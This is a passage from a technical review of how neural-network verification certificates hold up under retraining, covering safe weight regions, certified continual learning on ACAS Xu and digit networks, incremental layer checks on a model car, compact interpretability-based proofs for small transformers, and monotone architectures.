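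Gradient descent needs a quantity that changes smoothly, but accuracy changes only in jumps, so the method uses the probability that the network assigns to the correct answer during the search. At the end, it uses interval arithmetic to compute a certificate, which is a lower bound on accuracy for every weight setting in the box. If the search has made the box too large, this bound will be low.

In the search examined in detail, the box kept growing throughout the 1,000 iterations, but the boxes that left the most room for learning the next task came early. The search apparently gains volume by widening the limits on weights that hardly affect the output, while keeping the influential weights nearly fixed. The method therefore stops the search early and saves several boxes along the way. During later training, the program can project the weights into the nearest box or into the one that gives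 the best result on the current batch.

They can also freeze selected weights before the search. In a test with handwritten digits, a network learned to recognize one pair of digits and then a second pair, without being told at test time which pair a digit belonged to. With an ordinary box, its accuracy on the second pair averaged 20 per cent. Freezing the 5 per cent of weights that mattered most for the first pair raised this to 39 per cent. Accuracy rose to 73 per cent when a small sample of data from the second pair was used in advance to find the weights that pair would need, and 82.5 per cent of the weights were frozen. Results varied widely between the 15 runs, with standard deviations of 15 to 25 percentage points for these improved versions. Freezing 95 per cent of the weights left too little room to learn, and accuracy fell to between 5 and 7 per cent.

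The extra computation was moderate on this small network. Training on two pairs of digits took 43 seconds, compared with 16 for ordinary training. Computing the safe region accounted for 13 of the extra 27 seconds. An earlier method, InterContiNet, which starts from a large box and shrinks it until it meets the requirement, took 70 seconds.

A longer test split the ten digits into five pairs. After each pair, the program computed a new box and kept only its overlap with the earlier ones, so the network still met the requirements for every pair it had learned. The available space can therefore only shrink. In the hardest version of the test, the method performed about as well as methods that offer no guarantee. Storing 15,000 old examples and using them to compute fresh boxes improved its accuracy considerably.

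### What the certificate covers

These certificates are weaker than the formal guarantees discussed so far because they concern average accuracy. The small network would still meet a requirement of 99.9 per cent accuracy on the square after the training step that broke its property. The proof for the box of half-width 1/70 avoids this weakness because it covers every input in the square and every weight setting in the box. The general method could do the same by letting inputs and weights vary together, but its bounds would be looser.

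The average is also an estimate from a sample. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues correct for this with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true one. With 1,000 examples and 95 per cent confidence, the correction is 3.9 percentage points, so a certificate of 90 per cent on the sample guarantees a true accuracy of about 86 per cent. With 10,000 examples, the correction is 1.2 points. The examples must be independent draws from the data that the requirement describes, and they must not have been used to choose the box. The certificate doesn't apply if the data in deployment are different.

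Interval bounds also become looser with depth, because interval arithmetic assumes that all errors push in the same direction. Suppose every weight between two layers of 50 neurons has size w and a random sign, and each incoming value may be off by a small amount q. Interval arithmetic gives an error bound of 50wq for each neuron in the next layer, whereas errors with random signs would typically add up to about 7wq. After five such steps, the final interval is about 18,000 times as wide as the typical error. ACAS Xu networks have five steps between their first and last hidden layers, though their weights are not random.

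An allowance for a first-layer weight goes through all of this widening, while one for a last-layer weight goes through none. A search for a large safe box therefore tends to put most of the allowed weight change in the last layers. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues acknowledge that the early layers of a deep network may end up almost frozen.

Their larger experiments avoid the problem by updating only the end of the network. For CIFAR-10, they trained a ResNet18 on the first task and then changed only the final classifier. For language tasks, they trained a single linear layer on fixed numerical representations of text from large models. A classifier trained to detect hate speech in one collection of comments could then adapt to five others with a useful proved minimum on its original accuracy. In most cases, there was at most a slight loss on the new data. The certificate covers changes only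 to that layer and no longer holds if the underlying language model is retrained, because the layer would then receive different inputs.

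## A collision-avoidance network and a model car followed through retraining

Most of the evidence so far concerns rounded weights or random noise. Pham and Sun (2024) tested actual retraining in *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression*. They verified 102 properties on networks for four tasks, then trained the networks further on new data. After ordinary retraining, they could prove only 47 of them again. In *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, Cheng and Yan (2020) fine-tuned a model car's lane-following network four times in a row, and the network's safety property held every time.

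### What ordinary retraining broke

Pham and Sun trained 45 networks with the ACAS Xu architecture. These networks choose the advisory with the highest score, whereas the original ones choose the lowest. They proved that 42 of the 45 satisfy Katz and colleagues' property 3, which forbids the advisory "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is nearby, almost straight ahead and flying towards one's own. If every input is scaled to a range of width 1, the property's region fills about one part in 40 million of the input space. They took the new training data from the region of property 10, where "clear of conflict" is the required answer. After 20 passes through these data, property 3 still held in 37 of the 42 networks.

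Another network classified the handwritten digits 0 to 4. For 25 test images, Pham and Sun proved that changing every pixel by up to 0.01 never changed the label. They then added five outputs and 25 neurons in each of the three hidden layers, and trained the larger network only on the digits 5 to 9. None of the 25 properties held after retraining. All 25 also failed in a similar test with photographs, which used a pixel limit of 0.001. The last network predicted from census data whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars a year. Each of its ten properties required the prediction to stay the same when one person's recorded gender was changed, and all ten still held after retraining.

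The table gives the number of properties that survived, with the accuracy after retraining in brackets. The "full method" is the one Pham and Sun propose, described below.

| Networks | Accuracy before | Ordinary retraining | With synthetic samples | With 20% of old data | Full method | Full method with 20% of old data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 89.6% | 37 of 42 (89.3%) | 41 of 42 (89.5%) | 42 of 42 (90.8%) | 42 of 42 (89.4%) | 42 of 42 (90.7%) |
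| Digits | 98.8% | 0 of 25 (46.9%) | 25 of 25 (75.3%) | 23 of 25 (93.0%) | 25 of 25 (74.7%) | 25 of 25 (93.2%) |
| Photographs | 65.3% | 0 of 25 (37.0%) | 25 of 25 (29.6%) | 4 of 25 (46.8%) | 25 of 25 (33.0%) | 25 of 25 (39.8%) |
| Census | 84.8% | 10 of 10 (81.9%) | 10 of 10 (83.5%) | 10 of 10 (84.1%) | 10 of 10 (82.6%) | 10 of 10 (84.1%) |

Ordinary testing would have caught the digit network's failure. Its accuracy of 46.9 per cent is about what a network would score if it read nearly all the new digits, 5 to 9, correctly and every old digit wrongly, since the new digits make up slightly less than half of the test images. This is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier skills when a network trains only on new data. The verified images were old digits, so the network was probably misreading them even before any pixel changed.

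The aircraft networks' average accuracy, by contrast, hardly changed, so an accuracy test would not have identified the five that no longer passed verification for property 3. Some of those five may still satisfy it, because the study's verifier, DeepPoly, relies on bound propagation and can fail to prove a true property.

The digit properties were also lost in retraining, despite a wide margin. In a network trained only on the digits 0 and 1, one certificate guaranteed a score of at least 2.58 for 1 and at most −3.45 for 0, a verified margin of 6.03. When Pham and Sun retrained a network of this kind in the ordinary way on 2 and 3, again none of its 25 properties survived. The old certificate had no bounds on the scores for 2 and 3, because those outputs did not exist when the verifier produced it.

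Even without new outputs, a margin of 6.03 allows each score to change by only about 3, because the winning score may fall while its rival rises. Krukowski, Gorczyca and colleagues (2025), in *SHIELD*, state this half-margin rule as a theorem for networks that learn a series of tasks. They measure the change at the original sample, but the proof requires the limit to hold at every input in the region. In the small network, changing the output weight on h₂ from −1 to −1.2 leaves y unchanged at the centre of the square, where h₂ is zero, but lowers y from 0.1 to −0.1 at (1, 0), which breaks the property.

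### Using the old certificate during training

Kern and Teuber suggest using an old certificate to guide retraining, and Pham and Sun's method does this. The certificate stores a lower and an upper bound for every neuron. Before training, the program draws random inputs from each verified region, labels them with the old network's outputs and adds them to the new data. It draws five for each aircraft network and ten for each property elsewhere.

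Training penalizes the network whenever an input inside a verified region produces neuron values outside the stored bounds. New digits are far from the verified images, so this penalty acts almost entirely on the synthetic samples. If the network has gained neurons, a second penalty discourages changes to the old weights. The new neurons receive values from the old ones but send none back, so they cannot change the old neurons' values.

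Pham and Sun decided against completely freezing the old weights because some old features may need adjusting for the new data. Freezing them would have simplified the proof, because the old scores would have stayed the same for every input and the verifier would only have had to show that the new scores stayed below the winning one.

All 102 properties survived with the full method, and 101 survived with the synthetic samples alone. For the digits, adding these samples is close to keeping the 25 verified images in the training set, because each sample differs from one of those images by at most 0.01 per pixel. The experiment is therefore good evidence that retraining can preserve properties chosen in advance, but it doesn't measure robustness around other images of the old digits. Retraining with a random fifth of the old data gave much better accuracy on digits and photographs than the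 synthetic samples did, but it preserved only 4 of the 25 photograph properties.

The method added at most 9 per cent to the training time. It raised accuracy on the digits from 46.9 to 74.7 per cent, because the samples also helped the network retain what it had learned about the old digits. On photographs it lowered accuracy from 37 to 33 per cent, or from 46.8 to 39.8 per cent when a fifth of the old data was available. These networks had fewer than 5,000 neurons. Pham and Sun acknowledge that the verification step limits the method to networks that existing verifiers can handle.

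### Restoring a proof by moving biases

In one aircraft network, property 3 failed despite the synthetic samples and the penalty, so the program edited the output layer. Each output neuron adds a bias b to a weighted sum S. The certificate requires S + b to stay between a stored lower bound l and upper bound u, so b must be at least l − min S and at most u − max S. Changing b shifts the range of S + b without narrowing it, so no bias works if S varies by more than u − l.

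For the "clear of conflict" score, the bias had to be at least −0.13 and at most −1.14, which is impossible. The other four outputs had the same problem. Pham and Sun solved it by widening bounds that the property does not need. In the stored certificate, the score for a weak right turn was never below 2.04 and the score for "clear of conflict" was never above 1.75. These two bounds are enough to prove the property, so the program could double the weak right turn's upper bound from 2.39 to 4.77 and the "clear of conflict" lower bound from −3.35 to −6.70. The "clear of conflict" bias could then be anything from −3.48 to −1.14, and the program chose the midpoint.

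The edit restored the property and lowered the network's accuracy from 86.2 to 85.2 per cent. Widening the bounds further made accuracy fall steeply until the bounds had moved by about three times their original size, after which it levelled off. The midpoint rule may explain this, because each further widening by the same amount lowers the "clear of conflict" bias by 1.67 and raises the weak-right-turn bias by 1.19, and both changes affect every input, not just those in the region of property 3. With enough widening, the network would advise a weak right turn almost everywhere, which would satisfy property 3 but make the network useless. Choosing the allowed bias nearest to the old one would probably do less damage.

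### Intact properties after most digits were forgotten

In a longer test, Pham and Sun taught a network the ten digits in five pairs. They proved 25 properties after the first pair, 0 and 1, and then retrained the network four times. Their method kept all 25 properties throughout, but overall accuracy fell from 100 to 34 per cent. At the end, the network recognized 95 per cent of 8s and 97 per cent of 9s, which it had just learned, and 64 per cent of 0s and 78 per cent of 1s. It recognized none of the digits from 2 to 7. No properties or synthetic samples covered those digits, although Pham and Sun point out that in practice new tasks may bring new properties. When they kept a fifth of the old data, the final accuracy rose to 89.5 per cent and all 25 properties still held.

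They also ran the test with a fifth of the old data but without their method. After successive rounds, the verifier could prove 22, 24, 24 and 25 of the properties, so some that had failed after the first round became provable again without being repaired. On photographs, the counts were 18, 15, 17 and 8. Whether a property can be proved for one version of a network is therefore an unreliable guide to whether it can be proved for the next.

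### Checking the old bounds layer by layer

Cheng and Yan leave the training alone and ask how much of the old proof still works afterwards. They start from a layer-by-layer certificate with bounds S₁, S₂ and so on, and check each layer of the new network separately:

- The new first layer must map every input in the region into S₁.
- Each later layer must map every point in the old bound for its input into the old bound for its output.
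- The new last layer must map every point in the old bound for its input to an acceptable output.

If every check passes, the property holds, because any input in the region gives first-layer values in S₁, which give second-layer values in S₂, and so on to the output. This argument doesn't use the old weights. The old bounds are in effect a guess at a certificate for the new network, which the checks confirm. No check depends on the result of another, so a computer can run them all at the same time.

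The small network shows why it helps to store loose bounds. Its property follows from a tight certificate, with h₁ − h₂ ≥ 0 and h₂ ≤ 1, and also from a looser one, with h₁ − h₂ ≥ −0.05 and h₂ ≤ 1.02.

| Network | Lowest h₁ − h₂ | Highest h₂ | Tight certificate | Loose certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 1 | Passes | Passes |
| After the step on (2, 1) at rate 0.005 | −0.03 | 1.015 | Fails | Passes |
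| After the step on (2, 1) at rate 0.01 | −0.06 | 1.03 | Fails | Fails |

After the smaller step, the new output layer gives y ≥ 0.025 for all values within the loose bounds, so the property follows without any case splits. After the larger step, the property is false, so any sound check must fail. The bounds can't be loosened indefinitely, because if the certificate allowed h₁ − h₂ to reach −0.1, the old output layer would guarantee only y ≥ 0, leaving no room for that layer to change. Das and colleagues faced the same trade-off with their templates.

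Checking two layers together can succeed where single-layer checks fail. In an example adapted from Cheng and Yan, a network has two inputs between −1 and 1 and these neurons:

p = ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂)

q = ReLU(−2x₁ + x₂)

r = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

s = ReLU(2p + 2q − r)

Interval arithmetic limits p and q to 3 each, so the stored upper bound for s is 12. The true maximum is only 6, because p and q cannot both be 3 for the same input. Suppose retraining raises both 2s in the last line to 3.9. A single-layer check has to allow p = q = 3 with r = 0, which gives 23.4, so it rejects the old bound. An exact check of both layers together finds a maximum of 11.7 and accepts the bound, but the verifier has to solve a larger problem. For a six-layer network, Cheng and Yan suggest splitting the check into three problems of two layers each.

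If one layer fails its check, the verifier can compute a wider bound for that layer and propagate it through the layers that follow. Once the result fits inside an old bound, the rest of the old certificate applies. If it never does, the verifier has to show that no real input produces the extra values, which in the worst case means verifying the whole network again.

### Four updates to a model car

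The car in Cheng and Yan's experiment was a tenth of full size and followed a lane using a camera. Its network took a 224-by-224-pixel image and produced a number between 0 and 1, the horizontal position of the next point to steer towards. Cheng and Yan first trained the network on CIFAR-10 photographs, then replaced its last layer and trained it on labelled images from the track.

The researchers verified only the layers after the convolution layers, which extract visual features, because the available verifiers could not handle the entire network. To define the input region, they recorded the lowest and highest values of each feature across all the collected images and added a buffer. The guarantee covers every combination of feature values within the resulting ranges. A monitor on the car detected images whose features fell outside those ranges.

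Cheng and Yan then fine-tuned the network four times, starting each time from the previous version and keeping the convolution layers frozen. They split the verified layers into two parts and checked whether each part still stayed within the old bounds. The property held after all four updates. The checks took 37.5, 4.2, 4.7 and 8.5 per cent of the original verification time. The first figure is high because the original verification of the first network was quick.

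These percentages count only the slower of the two parts, assuming both run in parallel. The total computation could be up to twice as large, or about 75, 8, 9 and 17 per cent of the original, which is still a large reduction in three of the four cases. The paper's headline figure of 0.16 per cent comes from a different experiment, in which the weights stayed the same and the input region grew. There the verifier could stop once it found that the first part stayed within its old bound, because the second part had not changed. After fine-tuning, it has to check both parts.

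### Why the results differ

The updates differed greatly in size. The car's network kept the same task, and Cheng and Yan describe fine-tuning as training with a very small learning rate, such as 0.001. Pham and Sun trained their digit and photograph networks on entirely new classes, without examples of the old ones, at a learning rate of 0.01. Learning rates alone are hard to compare between networks, and neither study reports how far the weights moved, so the results cannot be used to test the margin-based limits of the previous section.

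Pham and Sun suggest that the similarity between new and old data explains the differences among their results. Their results fit this explanation, but the digit and photograph networks were also the only ones that gained new outputs. The census properties were unusually narrow as well. If the gender field has two values, each property compares just two inputs. The experiments did not vary these factors separately.

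The old bounds for the car were also loose. Cheng and Yan say the properties still held because the stored bounds usually contain more values than the network can reach. But in the aircraft network that needed editing, the range of every output had become wider than its stored interval.

Freezing the convolution layers also meant that the same camera image produced the same feature values before and after each update, so the recorded ranges still described the verified layers' inputs. If the convolution layers had changed too, Cheng and Yan would have had to record new ranges, and the old property could have covered feature values that no longer occurred in driving.

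Freezing can also help when a system grows. *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025) describes tests on linked controllers, such as those of vehicles driving in a platoon. When a new group joined a trained system, verifying everything after a full retraining took 236 seconds. Keeping the existing controllers and training only locally cut verification to 61 seconds.

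It remains unclear how often a routine update breaks a property of a deployed controller. Four updates to one car are too few for an estimate. Even if each update had a one-in-three chance of breaking the property, all four would leave it intact about one time in five. The 42 aircraft networks are a better sample, but Pham and Sun tested only one property on them, and they chose the new data because it required the opposite answer.

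### Verifying a network while it adapts

Some networks change too often for a separate verification after each update. Wei and Liu (2021), in *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates*, tried to verify such a network at every training step. The network had four layers, with 100 neurons in each hidden layer, and predicted a person's next three velocities from the previous three. The property required the predicted speeds and accelerations to stay within set limits. Over 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.001, the weights in a layer changed by at most about 0.0005 per step.

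Verification from scratch took 11.6 seconds per step on average. Reusing the previous division of the input region into 250 parts, much as IVAN reuses a search tree, cut this to 3.9 seconds. Wei and Liu then gave each weight a small interval and verified the resulting safe weight region. With intervals five times as wide as the largest single-step change, the average time fell to 0.43 seconds. When only the last layer changed, the program could also reuse the bounds on all the earlier layers, and the time fell from 11.4 to 0.12 seconds.

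The verifier proved the property for only about 93 per cent of the input region, measured by random sampling, and left the rest undecided. Verification from scratch covered only about 94 per cent. The method handles only ReLU networks and assumes that every earlier step satisfied the property. If a step violates it, the process has to stop until someone repairs the network. Faster weight changes also reduce the savings, because the weights leave their intervals sooner.

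### Newer measurements of survival

Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SafeAdapt*, retrained small networks that play grid games. The networks were required to make a safe move in every critical state, meaning any position where at least one move is unsafe. In one game, Frozen Lake, the player has to reach a goal without falling into a hole. After the networks had learned one layout, ordinary fine-tuning on a second left them safe in 88 per cent of the first layout's critical states, averaged over ten runs. But only 10 per cent of games on the first layout stayed safe, because the player's usual route passed through states where the networks now made unsafe moves.

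In Poisoned Apple, where the player must collect good apples and avoid bad ones, fine-tuning left the networks safe in 93 per cent of the critical states. Every game on the old layout was still safe, because the player never reached the states where it would have chosen wrongly. Test games would therefore have revealed the failure in Frozen Lake but not the one in Poisoned Apple.

A penalty on changes to important weights, a common remedy for forgetting, raised the first figure only to 94 per cent and left the second at 93. Keeping the weights inside a safe region, computed with the method of Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues, preserved safety in all critical states. It also matched the new-task scores of ordinary fine-tuning in both games, but did slightly worse on a larger Frozen Lake grid. The critical states form a finite list, unlike the input regions of ACAS Xu, so anyone could re-verify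 these networks by running them once on each state.

Retraining from scratch can change the results substantially even when the task and data stay the same. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) compares networks that differ only in their random seed. For digit networks, the standard deviation of certified robustness across seeds was larger than 9.85 per cent, the biggest improvement that any of 11 surveyed papers had reported for a new method. Each network's certified robustness is a total over many test inputs, so two networks with the same total may still be provably robust around different inputs.

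## One proof strategy applied to 151 separately trained transformers

Retraining a network from scratch can produce weights so different from the old ones that stored bounds are useless. The method of proof can still carry over if the new network solves the problem in the same way. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this on 151 small transformers that differed only in their random seeds. They wrote 102 proof strategies, each a procedure that takes any weights of a given architecture and returns a proved lower bound on accuracy.

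### The task and the mechanism

Each transformer reads four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and should return the largest. It has one layer, one attention head and 8,320 weights. Training used 384,000 random sequences, about 2.3 per cent of the 16.8 million possible ones. On average, the trained transformers gave the right answer for 99.92 per cent of all sequences.

An attention head scores every number in the sequence and gives exponentially more attention to numbers with higher scores. Gross and colleagues found that in one of the networks, the score rises by about 1.24 when the number rises by 1, so each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number that is smaller by 1. If the sequence contains one 50 and three 49s, the 50 gets 53 per cent of the attention. The head then copies whatever it attends to into the output. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but all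 four numbers are that small in only one sequence in 7,000.

The other networks had learned the same mechanism. A network's attention scores form a table with a row for each possible last number and a column for each number it might attend to. In all 151 networks, the dominant pattern in this table was that the score depended on the size of the attended number and hardly at all on the last number. This pattern was on average 620 times as strong as the next strongest, with a standard deviation of 130 across the networks.

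### How understanding shortens the proof

The brute-force proof runs the network on every possible sequence and counts the correct answers. It gives the exact accuracy but takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations. Each extra number in the sequence multiplies the number of cases by 64. For sequences of 20 numbers, Gross and colleagues estimate that brute force would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

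A shorter proof uses the way attention combines numbers. Take the sequence 50, 20, 30, 10 and a wrong answer such as 40. If we ignore the order of the numbers, the network prefers 50 to 40 when a sum of four terms is negative. Each number has one term, G, which multiplies its attention (before scaling the total to 1) by how strongly it favours 40 over 50. The terms also depend on the last number, which stays at 10 throughout. The condition is

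G(50) + G(20) + G(30) + G(10) < 0.

Now suppose the network is right on the two simpler sequences 50, 20, 20, 10 and 50, 30, 30, 10. Then

G(50) + 2G(20) + G(10) < 0

G(50) + 2G(30) + G(10) < 0

Adding these and halving the result gives the condition for the original sequence, so the proof only needs to check sequences with at most three different numbers: the maximum, the last number and one other. The number of combinations grows with the cube of the vocabulary size (64 here) but not with sequence length, so Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof. It also assumes the worst order of the numbers, which loses little accuracy because order barely affects these networks' outputs. The proof takes about 34 million operations, four million times fewer than brute force.

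The sub-cubic strategies rely on more of the mechanism. A number five below the maximum gets only about 1/480 as much attention as the maximum, so its exact effect hardly matters. The proof can group such numbers together and assume the worst case for them, but it then counts every sequence with a smaller number close to the maximum as an error. If it required a gap of at least five between the maximum and every smaller number, it could certify at most 77 per cent of the sequences.

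These strategies also handle parts of the calculation separately, which can lower the accuracy they can prove. Suppose a score has two parts, which are 10 and 0 when the maximum is 50, and 0 and 10 when it is 51. The total is always 10, but adding the lowest value of each part gives 0. Gross and colleagues avoid most of this loss by moving the average of one part, for each maximum, into the other part before looking for the lowest values, which doubled the proved accuracy.

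| Strategy | Operations | Mean proved accuracy | Standard deviation across the 151 networks, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.92% | 0.15 |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.31% | 0.87 |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% | 3.3 |
| Sub-cubic without the averaging trick | 2 million | 34.9% | 8.0 |
| Sub-cubic, approximating the last number's direct effect on the output | 2 million | 63.3% | 6.2 |
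| The same, with a cruder limit on the approximation error | 2 million | 0.0003% | less than 0.0001 |

The strategy in the last row certified only about 57 of the 16.8 million sequences, although the networks answered almost all of them correctly. A weak bound can therefore come from the proof strategy, even when the network is accurate and uses the expected mechanism.

### What has to be done again for new weights

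Each strategy consists of a mathematical argument and a computation. The argument shows that, for any weights of this architecture, the computation never returns a number above the true accuracy. Gross and colleagues had to prove this only once per strategy. Running the computation on a particular network's weights produces a record that completes the proof for that network. After retraining, the argument still holds, but the computation has to run again. This is quick here, since the cubic strategy took less than two minutes even for sequences of 20 numbers.

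Like an ordinary bound-propagation verifier, these strategies accept any weights. But Gross and colleagues built them around a mechanism they had found in one network, so the bounds are tight only for networks that share it. The 151 networks differed slightly in how closely their attention tables followed the single dominant pattern. For one group of strategies that relied on this pattern, those differences accounted for 41 per cent of the variation in the bounds. If a new network depended heavily on the order of the numbers, the cubic strategy would still return a true bound, but probably a weak one, because it assumes the worst order.

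*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes this method as a way to grade any explanation of how a network works. An engineer could use it to grade an explanation again after updating the network. If test accuracy stayed the same but the proved accuracy dropped sharply, the network probably works differently than before.

Like the certificates for safe weight regions, the guarantee is about average accuracy, but it covers every possible input and has no sampling error. The proofs also bound accuracy on separate groups of sequences, so a user who expects a different mix of inputs can reweight the groups. Gross and colleagues assume exact arithmetic and leave rounding errors to later work.

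### How often training finds the same mechanism

Language models vary more between training runs than transformers trained on the simple largest-number task. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five GPT2-medium models trained from different random weights. For each of the 98,304 neurons in one model, they searched the other four models for the neurons whose responses to 100 million tokens (words or parts of words) correlated best with its own. Such a large search finds some high correlations by chance, so they repeated it after randomly mixing the neurons in each layer and subtracted the resulting correlations.

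Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if the remaining correlation, averaged over the four models, was above 0.5. Only 1,253 neurons, or about 1.3 per cent, passed. The share was similar in Pythia-160M, another language model, and 4.2 per cent in GPT2-small. The threshold is arbitrary, as they acknowledge, but the neurons that passed often had clear roles. One responded almost exactly when the previous token contained a comma.

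Universal neurons seem to last once they have formed. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five models through training and found that over 80 per cent of these neurons were still universal at later stages. Removing them made the models' predictions significantly worse. Their persistence gives some hope that they would also survive fine-tuning, although fine-tuning usually changes the training data too.

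A proof strategy doesn't always need individual neurons to match across models. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues that separately trained transformers learn the same features but represent them in different directions, so lining them up requires a rotation. It predicts that tools based on weights will transfer between models less well than tools based on activations. The strategies of Gross and colleagues use weights, but they first multiply the matrices along each path through the network. Matching rotations cancel in that product, so the strategies need no alignment step.

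Attention heads match across training runs better than neurons do, but not equally well in every layer. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained 26 transformer designs, the smaller ones 50 times each and the 12-layer ones five times each. For each head, they found the head in the same layer of another run that distributed its attention most similarly over 100 prompts. In one eight-layer design, the average similarity was about 1.0 in the first layer, meaning almost identical, and about 0.70 in the fifth. Even 0.70 may overstate the match. Attention is never negative, so two unrelated heads would also have a similarity above zero, and the measure doesn't subtract this.

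The drop in the middle layers was larger in deeper models. In later layers, the heads that recurred least tended to matter more to the model's predictions, although the correlations were small and noisy, so a useful proof strategy could not ignore those heads. Bali and colleagues found that AdamW, a training method that shrinks the weights slightly at every step, made heads more consistent in the deeper models with almost no effect on performance. Gross and colleagues also used AdamW, but they didn't test whether it helped their networks converge on one mechanism.

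Coarser features recur more reliably across training runs. Bali and colleagues found that the residual stream, to which the heads add their output, was more consistent than the heads. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) reports very similar large-scale structure in four training runs of a small model, with differences in the details. A proof strategy that needed only this coarse structure would be easier to reuse, but it would have to assume the worst case for the details.

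Similar outputs don't imply similar mechanisms. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of separately trained models. Late in training, the predictions of larger models became more alike again, while those of smaller models never did. Bali and colleagues found the opposite trend inside their networks, where attention heads matched less well in deeper models. The two studies used different models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

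Some training runs turn out badly. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports eight runs of an ordinary training recipe, with only the starting weights and data order changed between runs. Five reached a perplexity between 19.0 and 19.7, but the other three ended at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5. *PolyPythias* (2025) covers 50 runs across five model sizes and describes training as highly consistent overall, with a few outliers.

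### Larger inputs and larger networks

The transformers that Gross and colleagues verified are far smaller than even GPT2-small, which has 124 million weights. They say they chose the simplest setting for testing whether a formal proof about a whole model can be shorter than one by brute force. They also ran their strategies on another 604 networks with longer sequences or a wider range of numbers. With the cubic strategy, they proved average accuracies of 94.1 per cent for five numbers, 91.4 per cent for ten and 88.4 per cent for twenty.

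With twenty numbers there are about 10³⁶ possible inputs, so the strategies work on large input spaces. But the network hardly grows, since going from four numbers to twenty adds only 512 weights and no layers. Gross and colleagues say it is an open question whether the strategies would work on larger networks. They expect the answer to depend on whether researchers can understand such networks, and they regard the difficulties in their proofs as difficulties in understanding. They may be right, but large models still have no such proof.

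The experiments suggest that this strategy may be harder to apply to deeper networks. The table of attention scores is a product of several matrices. Replacing the whole table with its dominant pattern leaves a small error. Simplifying each matrix separately takes less computation, but the proof then has to assume that the small errors combine in the worst possible way. The resulting error limit is orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which makes the accuracy bound useless. Interval bounds on deep networks become loose for the same reason. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors do not build up in practice, and suggest that later work might replace worst-case bounds with estimates of the typical case.

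### Explanations that follow training

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded that study, is working on such estimates. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), by a researcher at ARC, describes a plan to record each new piece of structure as it appears in a model's weights during training. A program would use this record to estimate how often the model will fail catastrophically, and training would then push the estimate down. If the record kept up with every update, retraining would no longer leave the explanation out of date.

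The reason for watching training comes from cryptography. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If the structure of trained weights could be hidden in this way, then in the worst case, studying the finished network would not explain how it works. An explanation would have to start with the original training and follow every later update, so a company that fine-tuned somebody else's model would also need the record of its earlier training.

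ARC's estimators don't assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose we check 1,000 of the numbers up to 2³⁰ and find that 530 have an even number of prime factors. Sampling suggests that 53 per cent of all the numbers up to 2³⁰ do. An estimator of ARC's kind starts by assuming that half do and corrects only for the numbers checked, so its estimate stays almost exactly 50 per cent. The aim is to estimate failures that *Low probability estimation*, a talk on this research, describes as too rare to find by random sampling.

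Such an estimate is not a formal guarantee, because it rests on assumptions that may be false. For example, it may assume that two quantities are independent if nobody knows of a connection between them. ARC expects that whenever an assumption fails, some structure explains the failure, and that the estimator could take this structure into account.

So far the method works on networks with random weights. For multilayer perceptrons, which are plain layered networks like those for ACAS Xu, ARC has an algorithm that estimates the average output more efficiently than sampling, when averaged over random choices of the weights. Training adds structure that random weights lack, and ARC's researcher writes that they don't yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of finding and using such structure. In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director gives a less than 50 per cent chance that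 explanations are not much harder to find than the behaviour they explain. He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete, and thinks that if the approach fails, this may well become clear within 6 to 12 months.

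## Guarantees that hold whatever the weights are

If the small network outputs max(y, 0) instead of y, its output is at least 0 for every input and every list of weights, so retraining can't break the property. Unlike a safe weight region, which covers only the weights inside it, this proof doesn't depend on the weights. It covers the original network, the version that failed after the training step on (2, 1), and every later version that keeps the max.

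The guarantee can hold even when the network is useless. For example, changing the output bias from 0.1 to −100 makes the output 0 on the entire square. Ordinary training on inputs from the square can't repair this, because the derivative of max(y, 0) is zero wherever y is negative. Engineers can avoid this problem by training on y itself, applying the max only in deployment, and recording how often it changes the output.

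Leaving out an input can also guarantee a property. A network without the gender field would satisfy all of Pham and Sun's census properties whatever its weights, although it might still infer gender from the other fields.

### Monotone networks

A network is monotone in an input if raising that input never lowers the output. A lender might require a credit score to be monotone in the applicant's income. One way to guarantee this is to use only weights of zero or more and activation functions that never decrease, such as ReLU. The biases can take any value. Raising an input then never lowers any first-layer value, so it never lowers any second-layer value, and so on to the output. Training can still use ordinary gradient descent if the network uses the absolute value of each stored number as the weight. Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so the guarantee also holds in floating-point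 arithmetic, provided the computer always adds the terms in the same order.

Monotonicity also makes some other properties easy to re-verify. If a network is monotone in both inputs, its lowest output on the square is at (0, 0), so after each retraining a single evaluation there is enough to check whether y ≥ 0 on the whole square. The small network's architecture does not guarantee monotonicity. Before the step on (2, 1), its output on the square never falls as x₁ rises, but only because the x₁ terms cancel exactly when both neurons are on. After the step they no longer cancel, and the output falls from 0.08 at (0, 0) to −0.0094 at (1, 0).

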